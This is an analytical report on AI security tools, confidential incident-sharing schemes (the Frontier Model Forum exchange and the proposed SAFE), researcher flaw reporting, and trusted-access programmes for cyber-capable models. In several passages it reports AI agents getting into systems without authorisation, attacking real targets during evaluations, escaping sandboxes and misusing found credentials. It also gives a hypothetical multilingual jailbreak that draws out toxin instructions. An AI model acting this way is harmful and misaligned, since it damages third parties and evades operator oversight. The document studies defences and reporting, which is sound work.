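Microsoft has published more detail about MDASH. In one test, the system found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in an unpublished driver, with no false positives. In another, it examined old versions of two Windows components and found 96 percent of 28 known flaws in one and all 7 in the other. Microsoft cautions that these historical results don't predict how many future flaws MDASH will find. They also call for care because Microsoft built the system's agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, which may have included some of the test cases. For the component with 28 flaws, Microsoft also wrote a plugin to help prove suspected bugs.

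The 16 new Windows vulnerabilities that researchers found with MDASH, four of them critical, are better evidence because nobody could have tuned the system to flaws that were still unknown. Still, this count doesn't show how many flaws MDASH missed or how much time engineers spent on the findings.

CyberGym makes it possible to compare several systems. It is a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in open-source projects. At the level that both Microsoft and NVIDIA used, the agent receives the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. Furgale and colleagues collected these results:

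| System | Open-source system | Tasks solved | Internet access | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft MDASH, version 2 | No | 95.6% | Not known | MDASH |
| Crystalline | No | 89.6% | Blocked | Opus 4.6 |
| NOOA | Yes | 86.8% | Blocked | GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI Daybreak | No | 85.6% | Not known | GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI Codex with a submission guide | Yes | 83.5% | Open | GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic Glasswing | No | 83.1% | Not known | Mythos |
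| OpenAI Codex | Yes | 64.9% | Blocked | GPT-5.5 |

NOOA has the best score of any open-source system in the comparison by Furgale and colleagues. It beats two of the four closed systems in their table, although they write that it beats most of them. NOOA used GPT-5.5, a closed model, so "open source" describes only the harness. A defender trying to repeat the result during an emergency would still depend on OpenAI to answer the requests. The comparison includes no NOOA run on an open-weight model, the combination that would best support the Alliance's case.

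Open-weight models can at least operate NOOA. In the researchers' tests of whether models understand its interface, GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used in its July investigation, passed 439 of 440 runs, and NVIDIA's small Nemotron 3 Nano passed 403. Most of these tests took one to five steps, but the ten models as a group did noticeably worse on longer tasks with more to keep track of.

The 22-point gap between NOOA and plain Codex probably overstates how much better the NOOA harness is at security work. Both used GPT-5.5 without internet access, but Codex gained nearly 19 points when it had both internet access and a guide to the benchmark's submission format. Some of its original failures may have come from submitting answers incorrectly, but the table can't separate the guide's effect from that of internet access.

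### How many people use the tools

There is little evidence of outside use. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 3,768 stars and 371 forks for OpenShell before the Alliance began, but developers can star (bookmark) or fork (copy) a project without running the software. Almost any company with a large network uses the kinds of tools on the Alliance's list, but being on the list doesn't show that a company uses the other partners' tools.

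A more recent figure comes from TRACE, a neighbouring project that builds on SPIFFE and other standards. TRACE is a standard for verifiable records of what happened while an AI system was running. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads from Python's public package library within ten weeks of TRACE's introduction in June 2026. That shows real interest, but automated systems often download the same package each time they rebuild a program, so the number of organisations behind the downloads could be far smaller. The Alliance also shares the credit for TRACE with the Coalition for Secure AI, which hosts the project's technical work and counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its members.

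A better measure would be how many organisations run a tool in production and how many outside engineers have had changes accepted into it. Neither NVIDIA's August post nor the Alliance's site gives these figures for the contributions as a whole.

### Open tools from labs outside the Alliance

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also publish security software that anyone can download. Most of it is for testing models or filtering their output.

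Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models, in October 2025. One model simulates the users and tools that the tested model interacts with, and another scores the resulting conversations for behaviour such as deception. Petri overlaps with PyRIT, which concentrates on attacks, but tests more broadly for bad behaviour. In the same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify content according to a policy the user writes. Shieldstral does a similar job. Meta has published LlamaFirewall, a set of filters that check an agent's work for prompt injection and insecure code.

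Google's OSS-Fuzz may have done more for ordinary software than any of these. Since 2016 it has tested open-source projects by feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. NVIDIA and Microsoft both advertise their tools with scores on CyberGym, a benchmark whose tasks come from 188 projects in OSS-Fuzz.

These releases do well on the first two tests because they have public downloads and all came before the Alliance. The best example of outside maintenance is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to connect to tools and data. Anthropic created it and donated it in December 2025 to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. The protocol isn't itself a security tool, but the supervisor in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox, can already inspect requests that use it. NVIDIA also lists Anthropic's Claude Code among the agents that people can run inside OpenShell.

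OpenAI's Codex can reasonably be called either open or closed. Furgale and colleagues count it as open source in their CyberGym table because OpenAI publishes the code of its harness, the program that runs on a user's machine. Elsewhere in the same paper, they group it with "specialized closed systems", which also makes sense because the model the harness relies on is closed.

Microsoft, an Alliance member, similarly gives away PyRIT but keeps MDASH for selected customers. The companies differ most over the weights of capable general-purpose models. NVIDIA and Mistral publish theirs, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best ones private. A defender can reasonably use testing tools, filters and sandboxes from both groups, regardless of who joined which coalition.

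## Sharing threat and incident information in confidence

Companies on both sides of the open-model debate keep some security information private. The closed labs exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. The Open Secure AI Alliance publishes tools for anyone to use, but it has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would report AI incidents in confidence. Both schemes rely on confidentiality to keep useful details from attackers and to make companies more willing to admit mistakes.

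### What the Forum's members tell one another

The agreement the Forum's members signed in March 2025 covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Suppose a tester at a lab finds that spreading a request over several languages gets a model to explain how to make a toxin. The wording that defeats the model's safeguards is a vulnerability. Evidence that a particular group has been using this method, such as its accounts and network addresses, is information about a threat. If the explanation would help somebody who couldn't otherwise make the toxin, the lab has found a capability of concern.

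The agreement also limits what the other labs may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security, so a lab couldn't use a rival's warning in a sales pitch. It may use the warning to improve its filters, test its models, repair its own systems or generate training data that closes a known safety gap.

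This limit is harder to keep for capabilities than for jailbreaks. If one lab says that its unreleased model can now break into a well-defended network unaided, engineers at the other labs learn what is possible and can't forget it when they plan their next model. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it describes the arrangements only in general terms.

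The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. It argues that a short list of serious risks brings together the teams that can fix them, while an open-ended mandate would overwhelm those teams with reports of little use. It also separates information sharing from incident reporting, which it defines as formal notice to a government body after an event that meets set criteria. At a NIST workshop two days after the brief appeared, the Forum said it had no part in mandatory incident reporting. It thinks near misses mostly belong in voluntary channels, because a broad legal duty to report them could make companies less willing to talk.

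Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part in the Forum's exchange. In February 2026 the Forum announced that it would pilot sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and in May it was still working on this. It isn't known to have admitted anyone since. SpaceXAI and Mistral would be plausible candidates, and both belong to the Alliance. If either joined the exchange, its staff would have to keep what they learned there out of their reports to SAFE. Small developers and hospitals will have to wait longer, although the Forum also wants to build channels to governments and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

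### Warnings about model copying

The best-documented use of the exchange concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. They object when a competitor violates their terms of service by sending their models huge numbers of requests to build a rival product.

Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models, especially from China. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. One source said US officials estimate that the copying costs American labs billions of dollars in annual profit, but outsiders cannot check that estimate.

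Sharing makes technical sense here. A copier who spreads requests across three labs may look like an ordinary heavy customer to each, and the labs would see the pattern only if they compared notes. But the labs also have a commercial motive, because cheap copies take away their customers. They don't have that motive when they warn one another about a toxin jailbreak.

The Forum's director also makes a security case for sharing. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that distillation passes on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the student model's weights, criminals can use the model without worrying about refusals. That is a real danger when the student is good at hacking, but a weaker reason for sharing when the copied ability is writing marketing copy. The labs haven't said which copied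 abilities justify sharing.

### What outsiders can check about the Forum's results

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, part of an outside assessment of AI companies, reported that the details of how the labs implemented and used the agreement were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* gave some of those details in February 2026. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used shared information to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or hacking that could come from a researcher or an attacker.

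In May the Forum added that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gave no example. Outsiders can check who belongs to the exchange, what it covers and what the Forum publishes, but not how many warnings members sent, how quickly recipients acted, or whether a jailbreak that one lab reported then stopped working on the other labs' models.

The Frontier Model Forum promised to say more about its dual-use resources later in 2026. Its *Publications* page includes related papers up to the end of July, such as one on testing models for biological and cyber risks in several languages, but the Forum doesn't identify which papers drew on confidential warnings. An outside researcher could try a known jailbreak on all six companies' models every week and record when it stopped working on each, but couldn't tell whether a fix came from a Forum warning or from the lab's own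 testing. The Forum could settle this at little risk by publishing a few old jailbreaks after every member had blocked them, with the dates of the warning and the fixes.

### What companies would report to SAFE

SAFE would collect accounts of AI agents going wrong in use, whereas the Forum's exchange deals mainly with weaknesses in models and the people who exploit them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented SAFE on 4 August as a draft for public comment. On 2 September the Open Secure AI Alliance listed it as a current request for comments, and the Alliance isn't known to have adopted it or issued a revised version since, so its duties don't bind anyone yet.

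Members would have to report three kinds of incident, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

- An AI system gets into or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

The draft also specifies that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that a company must report even if it believed the environment was a simulation. Four days before the draft appeared, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, and that one attack had reached a real security company's infrastructure, as SiliconANGLE reported. If Anthropic were a member, the draft would require it to report the incident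 despite the configuration error.

The rule on probing has a weakness because the duty to report begins when the operator suspects something, so a company that watches its agents closely will have more to report than one that hardly watches them. The other two rules close part of this gap because they depend on what the agent did. But if an agent spends a weekend trying to get into a supplier's network and fails while nobody is watching, the attempt may never be reported.

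Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks other companies could learn most from events like that failed attempt. He told Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that breaches make headlines, while an agent that tests a boundary and fails "never gets published". He also thinks ordinary vulnerability disclosure suits agents badly. The maker of a web server can patch a flaw and give it a number, but there may be no patch to issue when an agent finds and uses a password it shouldn't have, and the same agent may behave differently the next time.

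Members would report only certain near misses, and they would need to choose which ones carefully. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that, as of July 2025, even an AI "incident" had no agreed definition. A broad definition could overwhelm the exchange with reports. If a sandbox blocked a suspicious request in one in every 10,000 of Uber's 200,000 daily agent sessions, Uber alone would have 20 near misses a day, or about 7,300 a year. Most would be cases of an agent guessing the wrong folder name. A workable rule might cover repeated attempts after a refusal, or attempts that only one remaining control stopped.

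After an incident, members would have to preserve the agent's prompts, traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, an unsigned newsletter article, counts nine kinds of evidence in the draft, including records of human approval, and argues that an incident without such records may become invisible to institutions. The duty to preserve evidence will help only members that record it beforehand. A company whose tracing can switch off unnoticed, as NOOA's can, might know that data had left its network but not which instruction caused it.

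In return, members would get an analysis of control failures that recur across companies. The exchange could also publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. If four companies reported that agents had escaped through the same default network setting, SAFE could publish a safer default and a test for the old one, without naming the companies. This would be more useful than four separate accounts of the escapes.

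### The deadlines for an incident found on a Monday

Suppose a software company's coding agent finds an old access token and uses it to open a supplier's database, which holds records about the company's customers. An engineer notices at 10 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027. Axios reported most of SAFE's proposed deadlines, and Cybersecurity Dive added a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a "credible" exposure of their data. If every clock starts when the engineer notices, the company's calendar looks like this:

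| Date | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 January | Preserve the evidence and warn the supplier as soon as possible |
| Thursday 14 January, 10 a.m. | Reach the 72-hour limit for telling customers |
| Friday 15 January | Send SAFE an initial confidential report, after four business days |
| Wednesday 10 February | Publish a preliminary factual report, if appropriate, after 30 days |
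| Sunday 11 April | Give an update on repairs, after 90 days |

The order of the deadlines depends partly on the calendar. If the engineer noticed on Friday 15 January, the customer notice would be due on Monday, a public holiday in the United States, and the confidential report would be due the following Friday. The company would have to tell its customers four days before it had to tell the exchange, probably while it was still working out what the agent had read.

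When the clock starts matters more than the weekend. An alert on Monday might look like a supplier's mistake until Wednesday, when somebody connects it to the agent. If the clock started on Wednesday, the company would have two extra days but also a reason to investigate slowly. The working group could prevent this by asking companies to record both when the first alert came and when they recognised an incident.

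The Forum has warned that deadlines produce unreliable reports when they assume a company has already found the root cause. SAFE avoids most of this problem by asking for information in stages. A company can usually say within four business days which systems its agent reached and whether it has revoked the token, but it may need weeks to learn why the agent used the token.

The 30-day public report has a large exception. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft makes the report "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and almost any company facing a lawsuit could claim a legal constraint. Unless someone reviewed these claims, the companies with the most embarrassing incidents would be the most likely to publish nothing.

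### How the two schemes compare

| | Frontier Model Forum's exchange | SAFE, as drafted in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Six member companies | Organisations that join, which could include AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers and independent researchers |
| What they report | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | AI security incidents and certain near misses |
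| When they report | When they choose to | By fixed deadlines |
| Who reads the reports | Member companies | Those who analyse incidents for SAFE; affected organisations also receive a notice |
| What becomes public | General progress reports and guidance | Preliminary facts when appropriate, plus lessons, tests and detection rules |
| Who enforces the rules | No published penalties | No regulator; the Linux Foundation describes the aim as learning rather than enforcement |
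| Status | In use since 2025 | Draft |

As proposed, SAFE would be the more demanding scheme, and outsiders could learn more from it. But the Forum's exchange already exists, and its small membership has advantages. Six companies can agree on a secure channel, get to know the people they share information with, and notice if one of them never contributes. SAFE might have more than a hundred members, some of which compete directly or sell one another security products.

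An important open question is who would read the confidential reports. The drafters want independent governance so that no vendor controls the findings. This protects the conclusions from bias, but a company still wouldn't know whether a competitor's engineer will read its logs. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", and companies will want to know whether these observers see individual reports or only the lessons drawn from them.

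The closed labs and the Alliance's leading members already share confidential information in Akrites, whose backers also include OpenAI, according to Techzine. But that information concerns flaws in open-source code, while SAFE would ask companies to share information about their own failures.

### The comparison with aviation

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which pilots, air traffic controllers and others have used since 1976 to report mistakes and hazards. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using ASRS himself. A controller told him to stay out of restricted airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction, and he thought he had been cleared to enter. Nobody was hurt, but he reported the misunderstanding because the same one could kill people on another day.

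His report went to NASA, which can't punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can, had already agreed to give limited immunity to pilots who report. Under its policy, a pilot who files within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence for an inadvertent violation, unless it involves an accident or a crime. NASA removes identifying details and puts the reports in a database that anyone can search.

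The SAFE draft has no safe harbour, meaning a legal promise not to penalise those who report in good faith. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. That may be true of the companies he talks to, but supporting a draft is easier than handing over logs from their own serious incidents.

The Linux Foundation couldn't copy the FAA's promise, because it has no penalties to waive. Congress or a regulator would have to create a safe harbour, and it would need to go further than the one in aviation, because FAA immunity doesn't stop private lawsuits. A pilot who commits a minor violation fears the FAA most, but a company whose agent broke into a supplier's database may be more afraid of lawsuits from the supplier and its customers. SAFE's members could agree by contract not to sue one another over reported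 incidents, but the contract wouldn't bind anyone outside the group.

The comparison with ASRS is also weaker for the incidents that SAFE treats as most serious. Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told Axios that an agent's harness resembles a flight recorder, which investigators can read after an accident. But ASRS mainly collects written accounts from people, and it doesn't protect reports of accidents. Flight recorders are for accident investigators, who in the United States work for a separate public body with legal powers to obtain evidence. An agent stealing another company's data is closer to an accident than to Accascina's brief mistake. SAFE combines the confidentiality of ASRS with the evidence rules of accident investigation, but leaves out the legal powers that investigators need.

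ASRS also takes reports from individuals, so a mechanic can describe a dangerous practice without the airline's permission. SAFE's reporting duties would fall on organisations, so lawyers and managers would probably review a report before it was submitted. Letting individual engineers report confidentially would bring SAFE closer to the ASRS model.

Accascina's own objections concern legitimacy and publication. He writes that the draft gives no role to any international public institution, although the exchange would help decide what counts as an AI incident. He suggests letting bodies such as the OECD, which already runs a monitor of AI incidents, help set the categories and distribute the lessons, without access to confidential reports. He would also have the lessons published by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that someone other than the affected company can review. That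 would fix much of the weakness in the 30-day rule, and the drafters could easily add it before a pilot begins.

### Whether companies will report against their own interest

Economists have studied this problem since the late 1990s, when the US government began encouraging industries to set up centres for sharing security information. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modelled companies that each choose how much to spend on security. Without sharing, a company spends until another dollar of protection would save it less than a dollar. With sharing, it learns from the others' work and can reach the same level of security more cheaply, so it cuts its spending. Security may still improve overall, but each company is tempted to free-ride on the others' reports. Gordon and colleagues therefore conclude that companies need an incentive to contribute.

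Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model of competing firms, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other. They also found that sharing is worth more when firms sell close substitutes, and that larger firms gain more from it. These conditions fit the Forum fairly well, since its members are large and sell similar products, but SAFE's potential members vary far more in size and business.

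The two models differ on whether a warning replaces a company's own security work or makes it more productive, and both can happen. A lab that receives a ready-made jailbreak may skip a week of testing. But it may buy better monitoring if it receives a description of how agents behave before they escape a sandbox, because it then knows what to look for. SAFE's planned detection rules are mostly like the second example, which is a reason to expect labs to cut back their own security work less than Gordon and colleagues' model predicts. Neither model covers AI agents, though, and real companies also worry about reputation and lawsuits in ways that are hard to model.

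A simple calculation shows what would change a company's mind. Let *C* be the expected cost of reporting an incident, mainly from lawsuits and leaks, and let *g* be the value of the help the company gets in return. If it stays silent, there is a probability *q* that the incident comes out anyway, and the concealment then costs it an extra amount *P*. A company that cares only about money reports when

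*g* + *q* × *P* > *C*.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $400,000 and bring help worth $50,000, while exposed concealment would cost it $1 million. If concealed incidents come out 10 percent of the time, the expected benefit of reporting, including the avoided risk of exposure, is $150,000, and the company stays silent. If they come out 40 percent of the time, the benefit rises to $450,000 and the company reports. A safe harbour that reduced the cost of reporting to $100,000 would persuade it to report even at 10 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that a scheme without a safe harbour depends heavily on the chance that incidents come out by other means.

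That chance is much higher in aviation. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, pointed out that controllers can see a plane stray into the wrong airspace whether or not the pilot reports it, while nobody outside an AI company can see what its agents do. The exception is when an incident has a victim who notices, as OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face did, so OpenAI was unlikely to keep it secret for long. A near miss has no victim, so *q* is close to zero. Companies will report near misses only if doing so is easy and safe, or if they get something useful back.

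OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed embarrassing incidents in July without any exchange requiring them to, so the narrow calculation doesn't explain everything. Companies may disclose because staff insist, because they want a reputation for candour or because a competitor has just done so. Anthropic's account came ten days after OpenAI's. These motives are useful but weakest at companies the public has never heard of, which will operate many of the agents.

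SAFE would also invite free riders by publishing its lessons. It could give contributors early warnings and detailed analysis, then publish the general lesson some weeks later. Everyone would eventually get the protection, and members would have a reason to keep reporting.

### What US law protects

Antitrust law matters here because many of the companies involved are rivals. It forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, since technical warnings are very different from prices and business plans.

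The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives private companies an antitrust exemption, and protection from lawsuits over sharing, when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose and follow its rules. Before sharing, they must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November with a temporary extension. A company that relies on the act should check that an extension covers the day it shares.

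Even when it is in force, the act covers some kinds of AI security information more clearly than others. Congress had in mind information such as how an attacker broke into a lab's servers. A jailbreak may qualify as a way of defeating a security control, but a finding that a model can help someone make a biological weapon is hard to call a cyber threat indicator. The act also protects only the sharing, so if a company's agent steals a supplier's data, telling SAFE about it won't shield the company from a lawsuit over the theft.

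Distillation is an even harder case, because the act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service or licence, and the labs complain of such violations. They could reply that a business contract isn't a consumer agreement, or that copiers who use fake accounts are doing more than breaking terms. The antitrust risk depends on what the labs do with the information. It is much lower for a lab that learns to recognise copying and decides for itself whom to block than for labs that agree on a list of customers to refuse.

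Meserole, who represents the labs in this field, evidently doesn't regard the law on sharing information as settled. In his testimony, he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also asked when information that companies volunteer to agencies might become public. He advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, and two months later the Alliance proposed a new channel.

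Some reports are compulsory. California, for example, requires developers of the largest models to tell the state about critical safety incidents. But the Institute for Law & AI doubts that existing state laws cover a recent incident of autonomous hacking that caused little financial loss and no injuries. SAFE would cover such cases among its members because its first trigger is unauthorised access, whatever the damage. SAFE wouldn't replace any legal duty, so a company might have to write separate reports for a state agency, its customers and the exchange, each with its own deadline. A shared form would save work, as long as a confidential report to SAFE didn't automatically become a formal admission to a regulator. The Forum warns that companies will hold back if sharing information can trigger a duty to report it.

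### FLARE-AI and reports from outside researchers

Company reports leave out whatever the company hasn't noticed or doesn't want to admit. Independent researchers find some of it, but they have often had no good place to report it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes researchers who keep quiet because they lack legal protection, or who tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. The paper proposes a standard report form, legal wording that companies can adopt to protect good-faith research, and a centre that would pass each report to everyone affected.

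FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system released on 1 July 2026, puts part of that plan into practice. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on a dozen companies' models could spend a day or more filling in a dozen different forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. With FLARE-AI, the researcher writes one report, which has six compulsory fields and up to 30 more that appear if they are relevant. The software suggests which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive the report, and the researcher makes the final choice. It also produces a machine-readable version that recipients can sort automatically.

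The researcher doesn't have to decide whether a problem is a "vulnerability" or an "incident", which helps because experts disagree about the terms. FLARE-AI also accepts safety problems that a security team might turn away, such as biased answers. The one strict exception is child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess. A question at the start identifies these cases, and FLARE-AI sends people to the proper authorities without accepting the material.

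Zhu and colleagues developed the system after comparing 12 existing ones. They consulted closed labs Anthropic and Google and Alliance founding partner Hugging Face, among others. At its release, the system was a working demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Researchers could download the finished report and send it to other organisations themselves, which still saved most of the typing.

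FLARE-AI can't offer a researcher immunity, and a company that receives a report has no duty to act on it. Outside researchers also can't see a company's internal logs, so they will rarely learn of an agent misbehaving on a private network. They can do more about weaknesses in models the public can use, because the developer can't keep those weaknesses quiet just by saying nothing. Once several companies and a public database hold the same report, a developer that ignores it is more likely to be embarrassed. Outside reporting therefore raises *q* in the earlier calculation.

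## Lending defenders a closed model

Under trusted access, a lab keeps its model's weights private and lets vetted defenders send requests that its safeguards would block from the public. The lab can revoke access for anyone who misuses the model, but also for defenders who depend on it.

### Who got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it thought its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The eleven launch partners were the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase and nine technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could scan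 their own code and open-source projects.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. Of the donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and Alpha-Omega, a fund for securing open-source projects, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits pay for running the model, which participants can use to find flaws and draft repairs, but only the donations can pay a maintainer's wages.

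In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't check this estimate.

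Anthropic next expanded access in August, reaching more defenders but giving them less control over the model. It let business customers run Mythos 5, a newer model, inside its code-scanning product, Claude Security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic also set aside another $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. On 6 October it opened a three-tier programme to applicants and said that Glasswing members would move into the top tier.

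### From a suspected flaw to a released fix

When a partner scans its own software, it sees the results first and can fix the flaws without announcing them. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare, for example, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Fixing a flaw in open-source software takes more steps, because whoever finds it usually has no authority to change the code.

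One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Each finding starts as a candidate, which may turn out to be a serious flaw, a harmless bug or a mistake. According to Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard (2026), one of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some candidates without this check, for instance when maintainers ask for everything it has.

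The maintainer decides whether the report describes a real vulnerability, writes or accepts a fix, and releases a new version. Users aren't safe until they install it.

Until the maintainer gets the report, only Anthropic and the security firm know the details. But Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report in a public ledger. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from it, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

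Anthropic currently gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress. A shorter deadline leaves attackers less time to find the same flaw while it is still secret. But Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so a maintainer fixing them one at a time would finish about two in 30 days. Anthropic promises to try to agree on a pace before it sends many reports to one project, which matters more than the deadline for a project with ten reports waiting.

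### What each lab unlocks, and for whom

OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, began in mid-2026. In the table, Anthropic's rules come from its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and the descriptions of OpenAI's tiers come from Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* and TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
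|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | GPT-5.6 Sol with adjusted safeguards, for finding flaws, reviewing code and analysing malware |
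| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved defenders, after further checks | Specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for vulnerability research and writing exploits |

Both labs check applicants' identities. Anthropic requires a government photo ID from individuals and registration details from organisations. For Red Team Access, it also asks for proof of competence, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and background checks on staff. It aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, although high demand has been slowing Red Team reviews.

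OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18 and weighs each applicant's identity, intended use and risk. It also considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large security company can show more easily than a charity with one IT worker.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other things, at every access tier. A security company can also lose access if it uses the model to serve customers without approval. An earlier version of OpenAI's programme similarly restricted use to approved internal staff and work, so OpenAI could have removed a company that put the model behind a customer-facing product. OpenAI now has a separate scheme in which approved companies such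 as Cisco and Cloudflare build its models into their products.

Anthropic normally keeps data from approved users to look for misuse. Defenders therefore have to let the lab store records of some of their most sensitive work, unless they qualify for an exemption.

Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reported that OpenAI had committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships over six months. Defenders with few resources, such as water suppliers and community banks, get priority. Neither this figure nor Anthropic's $100 million is comparable to a cash grant, because each lab sets the price of the access it gives away.

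### 217 fixes or 629

In November, VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reviewed Anthropic's ledger and called the results a "staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), an article in the trade publication Infosecurity Magazine, reported that VulnCheck counted 5,276 flaws after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries. The ledger listed 217 of them as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report the remaining 193.

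Anthropic hadn't replied to the magazine by the time the article appeared, but its dashboard gives a higher figure. According to the dashboard, maintainers had released patches by 2 November for 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts for the German site KIberblick and found that the lower one, 217, covers only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. The 629 also include patches from maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report.

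The choice of count changes the trend even more than the total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 new fixes between 8 September and 2 November. VulnCheck's previous review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), reported that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in September. By the dashboard's count, maintainers had since released 208 more, for a total of 629. That count is probably closer to the truth, though it comes from Anthropic, and Garrity found that several of the company's lists didn't match. The dashboard's total is still only 12 percent of the flaws reported.

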